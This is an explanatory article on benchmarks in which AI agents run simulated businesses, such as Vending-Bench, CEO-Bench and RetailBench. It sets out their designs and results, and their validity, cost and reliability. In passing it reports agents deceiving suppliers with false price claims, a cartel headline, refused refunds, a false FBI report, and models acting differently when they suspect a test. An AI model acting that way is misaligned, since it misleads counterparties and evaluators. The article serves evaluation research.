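# Benchmarks for AI Agents That Run Businesses: Pricing, Inventory, Persuasion and Approvals

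## Business simulations and question-answering tests: what each measures

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are sets of questions with known answers. Since 2025, researchers have added benchmarks in which a language model runs a simulated business. The model orders stock, sets prices and writes to suppliers and customers, and each decision affects the state of the business the next day. Vending-Bench, an early example, simulates a year of running a vending machine; later benchmarks simulate supermarkets, online shops and software companies. Researchers hope that results from these simulations are a better guide to how a model would act in a real company than its scores on question-answering tests.

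### A day in a simulated shop

Suppose a language model manages a small online shop that sells kettles. On Tuesday morning, four kettles are left, and the supplier takes five days to deliver. A rival has just cut its price by 10%. A customer asks for a $60 refund because her kettle leaks, but the owner must approve refunds above $50. The model looks up last week's sales, orders forty kettles, lowers the price by $2 and sends the refund request to the owner with a short note. Then it runs the command that ends the day. The simulation records a few overnight sales, moves the delivery one day closer, deducts the rent and starts Wednesday.

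The model in this story is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The *environment* is the simulated world, including its rules, its data and a hidden state that the agent cannot look up, such as the number of people who would pay $35 for a kettle. The supplier, rival and customer are *counterparts*, meaning any other parties the agent deals with, whether fixed rules, a second language model or a person plays the part. A *run* is one complete pass through the environment, from the first day to the last or to an early end such as bankruptcy. Each run produces a *final score*, a single number that is usually an amount of money. Many benchmarks add *process measures*, which score how the agent worked during the run, such as the share of complaints it answered correctly. An *escalation* hands a decision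 to a person with the authority to make it, as when the agent passed the refund to the owner.

An agent's final score depends on both the model and the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its environment, supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and controls how much of the past it still sees. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash. Their harness deletes the record of past actions at the start of each simulated week but keeps the agent's instructions and a notes file. When they moved two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, into their makers' own coding products, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

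A question-answering test needs a much simpler setup. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model reads a problem and writes a short answer, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct one. A wrong answer to one question doesn't change the next. A question about the kettle shop might read: "The shop sells eight kettles a day and a delivery takes five days. How many kettles must it have in stock when it reorders?" The answer is forty. The agent in the simulation faces the same arithmetic, but it isn't told that the shop sells eight kettles a day. Sales may also drop to six a day the next week, and any unsold kettles stay on the shop's books.

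Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exam-style exact matching for at least part of the score, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### The argument from similarity

We might expect more from simulations than from question-answering tests because simulations more closely resemble running a business. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated wholesale shop built from real Alibaba.com listings. It lists four things that make a business hard to run: noisy evidence, delayed feedback, a changing market and obligations that never lapse. Buyers, suppliers and rivals also pursue their own interests.

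CEO-Bench shows how designers build in such difficulties. Its customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden maximum price and minimum quality. The agent has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. It pays for research immediately, but the product improves days or weeks later, and customers respond later still. Meanwhile, a competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in reaction to the agent's own improvements. An agent that overspends in the first month may not find out until the third, when several other decisions could equally explain the shortfall.

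It is reasonable to expect scores from business simulations to predict deployment better than exam scores do, because real companies have all these features and exam questions have almost none. But simulations resemble companies only to a degree, since designers can copy only the features they can write down. Chen and colleagues reduce the company's product to one quality number and leave out compliance, security and fundraising. Pan and colleagues replace the live storefront and the inbox with structured tools, so their results cannot show whether an agent could manage either. An agent may also recognize that its situation is a test, which is called *simulation awareness*, and treat customers it considers fictional differently from real ones.

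Testing in a live business would avoid these gaps, but Pan and colleagues think it is a poor first test. Errors can waste capital, mislead real customers or break the law, and nobody can undo the losses. The market also changes between tests, so a second model would not face the same conditions as the first.

### How errors add up over a hundred steps

Another argument for simulations is that they can run for many steps, over which small differences in reliability become large. Suppose one agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. On an exam they would score 99% and 99.9% and look almost equal. But if a task needs every step to be right and the steps are independent, the first agent's chance of a flawless run of N steps is 0.99^N. Over 100 steps that is about 37%, compared with about 90% for the second agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note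 in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that with 99% reliability per step, the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

This calculation is a poor forecast for a shop, though, because it counts a run as lost at the first mistake, whereas a kettle priced a dollar too low costs the shop only a few dollars. Many mistakes can also be repaired. An agent that orders the same stock twice may notice the next morning and cancel the extra order. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repair with a model that uses invented probabilities, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive.

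In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They found that agents recovered and completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Feedback accounted for much of the difference in recovery. Programming agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the software environment returned rich feedback, while agents operating a computer tended to notice the error and stay stuck. Recovery may be even harder for an agent running a shop, since a bad price slows sales without producing an error message.

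Errors also cluster. In the same study, a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

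Clustered errors can make the true figure higher or lower than 37%. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, so 99% of all steps are correct. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 runs will have none. If they come in bursts of ten, with each burst in a different run, 90 runs will have none. But if the 99% was measured on short tasks, and early errors cause later ones, long runs will do worse than independence predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, reports results on both sides of the prediction. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independence predicts 33%. The ten models averaged 76.3% on the short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, where the same calculation, applied to the average, predicts about 34%.

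It is also unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant risk for each minute that a human would need, which gives every agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 he dropped this idea and concluded that the risk declines. Zhao replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curve behind both conclusions can't show how risk changes within a task, because its long and short tasks are different tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces a curve that looks like declining risk. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using these runs and assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao finds signs of rising risk for five leading models in one release of the data. In a later release,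 the result depends on how researchers obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, though later steps may be harder.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and predicts that runs will end either well or in collapse. On CEO-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. No per-step reliability figure would have predicted that spread, which is a good reason to evaluate whole runs.

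### Tradeoffs

A *tradeoff* is a choice in which improving one measure worsens another. Business simulations include tradeoffs by design, but exam questions rarely do, because a question with two defensible answers is hard to mark. Business Arena has examples in pricing, inventory, persuasion and approvals.

A higher price earns more on each sale but sells fewer units. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average margin of 52% per order and sold about 66% of its stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 39% and sold 94%. Either can be a sensible way to run a shop. MiniMax M2.5 did worse than both models on both measures, with a margin of 12% and less than 40% of its stock sold. Managing inventory means balancing the risk of running out against the cost of holding too much. In Business Arena, idle cash is expensive because of a fixed daily overhead, and unsold stock is expensive because of storage fees and a discount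 on whatever remains at the end.

A sales agent can win over a hesitant buyer with a claim that isn't true of the product, so Pan and colleagues score the share of inquiries that end in a sale separately from the share of replies that are factually sound. Their fifteen models show no clear trade-off between the two scores, but a benchmark still has to measure both to find out whether an agent makes untrue claims to win sales.

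An agent in Business Arena must apply for permission before it enters a market, then wait for approval. If it sells without waiting, it earns revenue earlier but later pays substantial fines. The owner of the kettle shop faces a milder form of this problem, because an agent that escalates every refund is safe but saves her no work.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps, but a model that had memorised the answers would score well without reasoning. In a business simulation, if a language model plays the supplier and grants discounts in return for promises that nobody enforces, the final balance partly reflects skill at making empty promises. Chen and colleagues see this flaw in Vending-Bench. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*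 (2026) cites an audit in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for incorrect work.

A *reference strategy*, a fixed policy that people write and run in the same environment, helps readers interpret a score by showing what was attainable. In CEO-Bench, a simple rule that used no language model ended with $15.8 million, more than the $12.6 million from the best run by any model. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of room for improvement. It also raises doubt about whether the benchmark measures adaptation to a changing market, as they intended, because a rule that never changes its prices beat every agent that tried to adapt. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, since they chose its settings by searching through many versions in the same simulation.

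*Predictive validity* is how well a benchmark score forecasts behaviour or results in real use. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, it may measure arithmetic perfectly but not predict who would run a shop well. Measuring predictive validity requires a second set of results from outside the test. A common method is to compare how the systems rank in the two sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same in both, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

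In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) want benchmarks to rank agents by this standard. They report that, in an industrial maintenance competition, the rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for execution (13 teams). The execution figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with so few teams the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. An agent benchmark may therefore predict poorly even within one competition, and a real plant would differ from the leaderboard far more than the hidden evaluation did.

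Checks against real use are rare. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with any evidence of construct validity. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which test results and usefulness diverged. In one, a widely deployed hospital model missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered the cases to support an argument, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures occur. The cases come from fields such as medicine, education, software and law, and none involves a simulated business.

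### The case for question-answering tests

Exam-style tests have lasted for practical reasons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public, with reproducible results and clear metrics. Marking is also trivial when the answer is known, whereas grading an agent over many steps is itself a research problem.

Cost also limits how many runs researchers make. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 on some 21,000 agent runs, or roughly $2 each, but the best CEO-Bench run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost $348 in model fees alone. Chen and colleagues made three runs per model. An exam of 1,000 independent questions on which a model scores 80% has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, whereas an average of three runs is very unreliable if one makes a fortune and two go bankrupt. More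 runs make the results more reliable. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times and found that rankings from separate sets of five runs agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

A question-answering test can also isolate a skill. A model that fails the question about forty kettles has made a mistake in reading or arithmetic, but a simulated shop may run out of kettles because of an arithmetic mistake, a lost note, a late supplier or a fault in the harness.

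The claim that simulations predict deployment better than question-answering tests do is a hypothesis, which could be tested by ranking several models on their test scores, their simulated results and their performance in a real shop. If it holds, the simulation ranking will be closer to the real-shop ranking than the test ranking is. The same should be true of conduct, such as how often an agent misleads a customer or skips an approval. Real-shop results are the hardest to obtain, which is why trials with real money matter so much. The hypothesis could also fail because general ability drives all three rankings, in which case test scores will predict real results about as well as simulations do, at a fraction of the price.

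## Vending-Bench: running a vending machine for a year

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench* to measure *long-term coherence*, an agent's ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal over a very long series of steps. They are the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. A vending machine was a good subject because it is about the simplest kind of shop. They kept each step easy so that failures would more likely come from a loss of coherence than from hard problems. Andon Labs has since replaced this version with Vending-Bench 2, but the first paper remains the fullest account of how the simulation works.

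### The original benchmark

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can send and read email, search the web, and check its bank balance and the stock in its storage room. It can act on the machine only by writing instructions to a *sub-agent*, a second agent that stands in for a human worker and has tools for filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. The machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones.

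The harness shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent can keep older information in a scratchpad and two databases. Each tool moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning, when the agent gets a list of sales and any new email. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

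The agent deals with suppliers only by email. It finds real wholesalers through web search and writes to them, and a simulated reply arrives the next day. To produce the reply, the simulation looks up the wholesaler's actual products online, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes in the wholesaler's name. To order, the agent must send the product names and quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods reach the storage room a few days later.

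A formula decides what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, the number of units that would sell per day at that price, and a *price elasticity*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. The simulation stores these three values and calculates sales once a day. In simplified form:

expected sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price) × day of week × month × weather × variety

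As an invented example, suppose the agent pays $1.50 for a bottle of cola that has a reference price of $2.50, base sales of six a day and an elasticity of −2. At $2.50, the agent sells six bottles and makes a profit of $6.00 a day. At $3.00, the price is 20% above the reference, so sales fall by 40% and profit drops to $5.40. At $2.00, the agent sells 8.4 bottles a day on average but makes only $4.20. The most profitable price is about $2.63, which yields a profit of about $6.08 a day.

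The other factors then raise or lower the result. A sunny weekend in June brings more sales than a rainy Monday in February. A good mix of products also raises sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half. Finally, the simulation adds random noise, rounds the figure and caps it at the number of items in the machine. The agent sees none of these values and has to infer them from its sales. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that a drink it was reordering sold six or seven units on an average day and eight to ten at weekends.

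### Results from 2025

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, with five runs each. The final score was net worth, which counted cash in the bank, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its purchase price. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did it for five hours through a chat window and finished with $844.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The other seven models averaged less than the person, and four of them ended with less than the $500 they started with. Even Sonnet was erratic. It sold an average of 1,560 items per run but none in its worst run, and only three of its five runs increased its net worth.

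The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person's single run, which covered 67 simulated days, whereas o3-mini got as far as day 222. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models did, but they base this partly on the participant's view that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely even over many runs.

Most failures began with a delivery date. After an order, the agent received an email with the expected day of arrival. When that day came, it told the sub-agent in the morning to fill the machine, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The sub-agent reported an error because the storage room didn't contain them. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents treated the error as a crisis:

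- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept deducting $2 a day, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- In its worst run, o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them. It went on like this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.
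- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, though the goods had arrived after its only check of the storage room. It demanded $30,926.50 and gave the supplier one second to pay.

A few agents recovered. After hundreds of messages declaring that it had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed that a delivery email was more recent than its attempt to fill the machine, and it started selling again. Unlike the programming agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, these agents got little useful feedback. The error reported missing goods, and the agent had to work out that they were just late.

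One small ambiguity set off many failures, which matters for interpreting the scores. A competent manager should cope with a late delivery, but if the confirmation emails had given an hour of arrival, some of the runs that collapsed might have gone well, and the ranking might have been different.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the agents' history outgrowing the 30,000 tokens could not by itself explain the breakdowns. They compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

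That correlation, however, depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. But the higher correlation doesn't show that full memory caused the failures. A model that uses fewer messages per day fills its memory later and also reaches a later date before the limit of 2,000 messages, so the two dates would rise together anyway.

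Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, so a shortage of space seems unlikely to have caused the failures, at least for that model. The agents may still have failed to use what they had saved. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read it again.

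Vending-Bench also varied the daily fee. A fee of $5 a day ended every run of GPT-4o mini before day 100, but surprisingly, removing the fee did not increase sales. With no fee to pay, the agent tended to skip days without doing any business.

### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025, after operating vending machines in real offices. The company says it used this experience to make the simulation messier. The agent, under the name Charles Paxton, manages an outdoor machine in San Francisco for a fictional company. It again starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. The fees total $730 over a year, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The run ends if the agent misses the fee for more than ten consecutive days.

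Otherwise, every run lasts a full year. This removes a distortion in the original, where an agent that used many messages per day had fewer days to sell. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders.

Suppliers are much less reliable than before. Some quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then try to substitute a worse one, and even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries may come late, and a supplier that has served the agent well for months may go out of business, so an agent that depends on one wholesaler can end up with an empty machine. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds, which some models have refused to pay.

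The final score is now only the bank balance after one year, and the agent's instructions include this rule. Stock left in storage on the last day adds nothing to the score, so a good manager lets it run down in the final weeks. The best run of 2025 would have counted as a loss under this rule. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. It reached the highest net worth of all its runs but finished with less than $500 in cash.

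### One order, from search to sale

Suppose the agent needs bottled drinks. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails several to ask for prices. Its inbox refreshes overnight, so each round of bargaining takes at least a day. One supplier asks $2.40 a bottle, and another accepts $1.50 after two rounds. The agent orders 60 bottles from the second, gives the address of its storage room on Mission Street and pays $90. The payment is risky because the supplier may turn out to be dishonest or bankrupt.

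A few days later, the bottles arrive in storage. The agent moves some into the machine on Bay Street and sets the price at $2.15. These figures are realistic. In a July 2026 game between rival machines, agents bought drinks at $1.50 and one proposed a minimum price of $2.15, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) summarises. A machine without rivals nearby may be able to charge more.

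Each bottle earns a profit of $0.65, or 30% of its selling price. The whole order brings in $129, of which $39 is profit before fees. If the machine sells six bottles a day, the order lasts ten days, during which the fees come to $20. That would leave $19 from the drinks, so the agent needs several products that sell well. A single refund of $2.15 cancels the profit on more than three bottles. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash.

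The purchase price matters most in this calculation. If the agent had accepted the first supplier's price of $2.40, it would have lost $0.25 on every bottle at the same selling price. It could have charged more, but then it would have sold fewer bottles.

### Scores and what explains them

The latest standings date from mid-November 2026. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $15,515. Astra had led by more than $4,000 on the 23 September leaderboard. On 24 September, Andon Labs added three models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with six runs each instead of the usual five. The table combines these reports but omits several models that had entered the upper ranks by November.

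| Model | Average final balance | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 23 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 23 September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 23 September |
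| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | 23 September |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, far less than the uncertainty Andon Labs reports for either score. The gap of more than $4,000 between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to dismiss. A run costs $810 in model fees with Astra but $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much.

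Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. Its predecessor, Fable 5, was one of the strongest models in CEO-Bench, which simulates a software company. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but it is a reason to doubt that the two simulations measure the same business skill.

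Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The original benchmark was meant to test for steady activity, but its agents grew less active as the months passed.

In the earlier cola example, the purchase price has a large effect on profit. If the agent pays $1.00 a bottle instead of $1.50 and adjusts its selling price, its best daily profit rises from about $6.08 to $9.08. If it pays $2.10, its best daily profit is about $3.27. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 overpaid suppliers, according to Andon Labs, as quoted by Futurism. It bought soda cans at $2.40 and energy drinks at $6, and it once paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda in one of its runs.

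This explanation comes from reading the records of the runs, because the score doesn't contain it. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate vending machines at several sites, uses process measures because final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, two agents could both end the year with $9,000, one after steady trading and the other after a very profitable spring and six idle months.

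It is also hard to know how good $16,000 is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. Gemini 4 Carbon reached about a quarter of that. In September, Andon Labs put the growth of the record score at $822 a month. At that pace, it would take almost five years to get from Astra's score to $63,000. The fixed rule in CEO-Bench is a more solid point of comparison than this estimate because Chen and colleagues ran it in the same simulation as the models.

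### Limits of the simulation

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Andon Labs keeps the benchmark's code closed. The open-source project elizaOS looked for a runnable version in May 2026, found only a supporting library and related tools, and wrote its own from the description in the paper. Such a copy can follow the published rules but can't reproduce the official scores, since it may simulate suppliers and customers differently. Epoch AI takes its figures from the public leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent test. There is a good reason to keep the code closed, though, since developers could otherwise train their models on the exact simulation.

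Demand also comes from a language model. In Backlund and Petersson's published design, GPT-4o estimates how many people would buy a bag of crisps at a given price, and the formula uses no sales data from real machines. Another language model may make similar assumptions about prices and customer behaviour, which could make the simulated market easier for it to predict than a real one. The formula also has no term for reputation, so cheating a customer has no effect on later sales, whereas the owner of a real machine in an office would soon hear about it.

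The suppliers, also played by a language model, raise a similar problem. Agents can win discounts from them with false claims, as well as with the empty promises that Chen and colleagues criticised. In one run described by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for soda at $1.00 but ended up paying $1.35. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice, or might have been unable to sell at that price. Honest agents can still do well. GPT-6 Astra did, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But in some other runs, agents made part of their money by deceiving suppliers that were unusually easy to deceive.

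The results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is in a simulation. According to 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, and also found problems with the model's memory. Still, a model that suspects it is in a simulation may do better in a real shop than its score suggests.

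Awareness of the simulation could also distort results in the other direction, if a model lies or takes risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the benchmark offers individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are. Petersson still takes the misconduct seriously. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

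## RetailBench: stocking a supermarket

*RetailBench* simulates a supermarket and bases demand on a real chain's sales records, whereas Vending-Bench uses a language model to estimate demand for each product. Stock in RetailBench can also expire before it sells.

### How much to order

The simplest version of the tradeoff between running out and overstocking is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must place one order before knowing the day's demand. Suppose a shop buys bread at $1 a loaf, sells it at $3 and cannot sell leftovers the next day. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 loaves, so the average is 15.

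To find the best order, consider the value of one more loaf. Let p be the price, c the cost and s the *salvage value*, which is what the shop can still get for an unsold loaf (here, nothing). If the extra loaf sells, the shop gains p − c, or $2. If it doesn't, the shop loses c − s, or $1. A loaf added to an order of 15 has about an even chance of selling and is worth roughly 50 cents on average. A loaf added to an order of 20 has a one-in-three chance, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. The shop should therefore order up to the quantity q at which

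probability that demand is at most q = (p − c) ÷ (p − s)

Here the right-hand side is 2/3, so the best order is 20 loaves, two thirds of the way from 0 to 30. With that order, the shop on average sells 13.33 loaves, takes in $40 and pays $20, for an expected profit of $20. If it orders 15, the average demand, it sells 11.25 on average and its expected profit is $18.75.

Suppose the product were one that keeps, such as canned soup, and an unsold can were still worth 90 cents the next morning. The ratio would then be 2 ÷ 2.1, or about 95%, and the best order would be 28 or 29. A supermarket also has to order several days ahead, without knowing the distribution of demand.

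### The simulated supermarket

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its prices, costs, customer numbers and the response of sales to price on records from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. It includes 96 products in 20 categories. The agent starts with 30,000 in simulated money and pays 600 a day in rent, so a shop that bought and sold nothing would last 50 days. The storeroom holds 15,000 units, but the shelves have room for only 40 of the 96 products, and customers can buy only what is on the shelves.

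Each product has five possible suppliers, which differ in cost, quality and delivery time. Goods arrive days after the order, and if the storeroom is full they wait until there is space. The simulation tracks the age of the stock and removes anything past its shelf life.

A standard model from economics, the *multinomial logit*, determines what customers buy. Every product on the shelf has a utility U, which depends on its basic appeal and its price, and also on reviews and news. Buying nothing has a utility of 0. In the model's basic form, the probability that a visitor buys a given product is

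exp(U of that product) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(U) over all products on the shelf)

Suppose the shelf holds only two soups, each with a utility of 0. A third of visitors buy the first soup, a third buy the second and a third buy neither. If a discount raises the first soup's utility to 0.7, about half of visitors buy it and a quarter buy the other. Half of the first soup's new buyers would otherwise have bought the second, so an agent that looks only at the discounted product will overestimate how much the discount increased total soup sales. RetailBench uses a more elaborate version that first sets demand for each category and then divides it among the products.

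Customers also leave reviews and return goods. Better suppliers bring better ratings and fewer returns, and ratings affect later sales. The review texts come from a collection of Amazon reviews. News items, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from financial articles, sometimes change demand or suppliers' costs, but many have no effect.

The agent can look up its stock, cash, past sales, supplier quotes, average ratings, return rates and the news. It can't see suppliers' quality scores, customers' utilities or the effect of a news item. So it knows a supplier's price from the start but learns about quality only after selling some of that supplier's goods.

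The simulation is only partly realistic. It uses real sales data, but reviews, returns and suppliers follow rules that the designers wrote, and the shop has no competitors, promotions or staff. Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against using it to forecast a real store's finances.

### How long the shops lasted

Zhang and colleagues submitted two papers named RetailBench in 2026, one in March and one in June. The June paper has the same text and results as the current version of the March paper. An earlier version of the March paper tested eight older models at three levels of difficulty, and its scores are not comparable with the current ones.

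The current version tests seven models over 180 simulated days. Zhang and colleagues tried up to three harness designs per model. In ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflection adds a review of past performance, and Plan-and-Act separates planning from execution. The table shows each model's best run, chosen first by how long the shop stayed open. The *oracle* in the last row is a reference strategy with access to hidden parts of the simulation.

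| Agent | Days open | Final net worth | Units sold | Returned | Expired | Days with a stockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 6.5% | 1.1% | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 116 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 | 12.3% | 4.1% | 62 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 23,521 | 10.8% | 0.5% | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 | 10.5% | 6.6% | 48 |
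| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 7,016 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 14 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 | 10.3% | 5.8% | 24 |
| Oracle | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 122 |

Every model lost money. Even GPT-5.5 ended with less than the 30,000 it started with. Four of the seven models' shops closed between days 58 and 73, only 8 to 23 days later than a shop that did nothing. These are the best runs, so typical runs were probably worse, and choosing the best run favors models that had more attempts. GPT-5.5 ran only with ReAct because of its cost. None of the models in the Vending-Bench 2 table above were tested, so stronger models may do better.

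The oracle's final net worth was more than five times that of GPT-5.5, but rent, which comes to 108,000 over 180 days, exaggerates the difference. Before rent, GPT-5.5 earned about 102,000 and the oracle about 210,000, roughly twice as much. GPT-5.5 earned almost as much per unit as the oracle (0.75 versus 0.78) but sold half as many units. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold more units than GPT-5.5 but earned only about 0.54 on each.

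It is unclear how much of this gap an agent could close. The oracle has information that the agents lack, so its score may be out of their reach. But its rules are handwritten, so a better strategy may exist. A simple stocking rule limited to the same information as the agents would be a fairer comparison.

*MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an online seller for 365 days using 98,843 real product records, and it has a human baseline instead. Agents did substantially worse than that baseline over 48 runs with eight models and two harness designs. If the human participants saw only what the agents saw, hidden information cannot explain the gap.

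### Errors in ordering and pricing

Sales in RetailBench were probably low partly because the agents paid attention to too few products. The oracle checked, ordered or repriced 38 products a day, while the models dealt with one to eight. A good manager may not need to check every product each day, but the agents also overlooked 33% to 88% of the cases in which a product was selling especially well or had run out.

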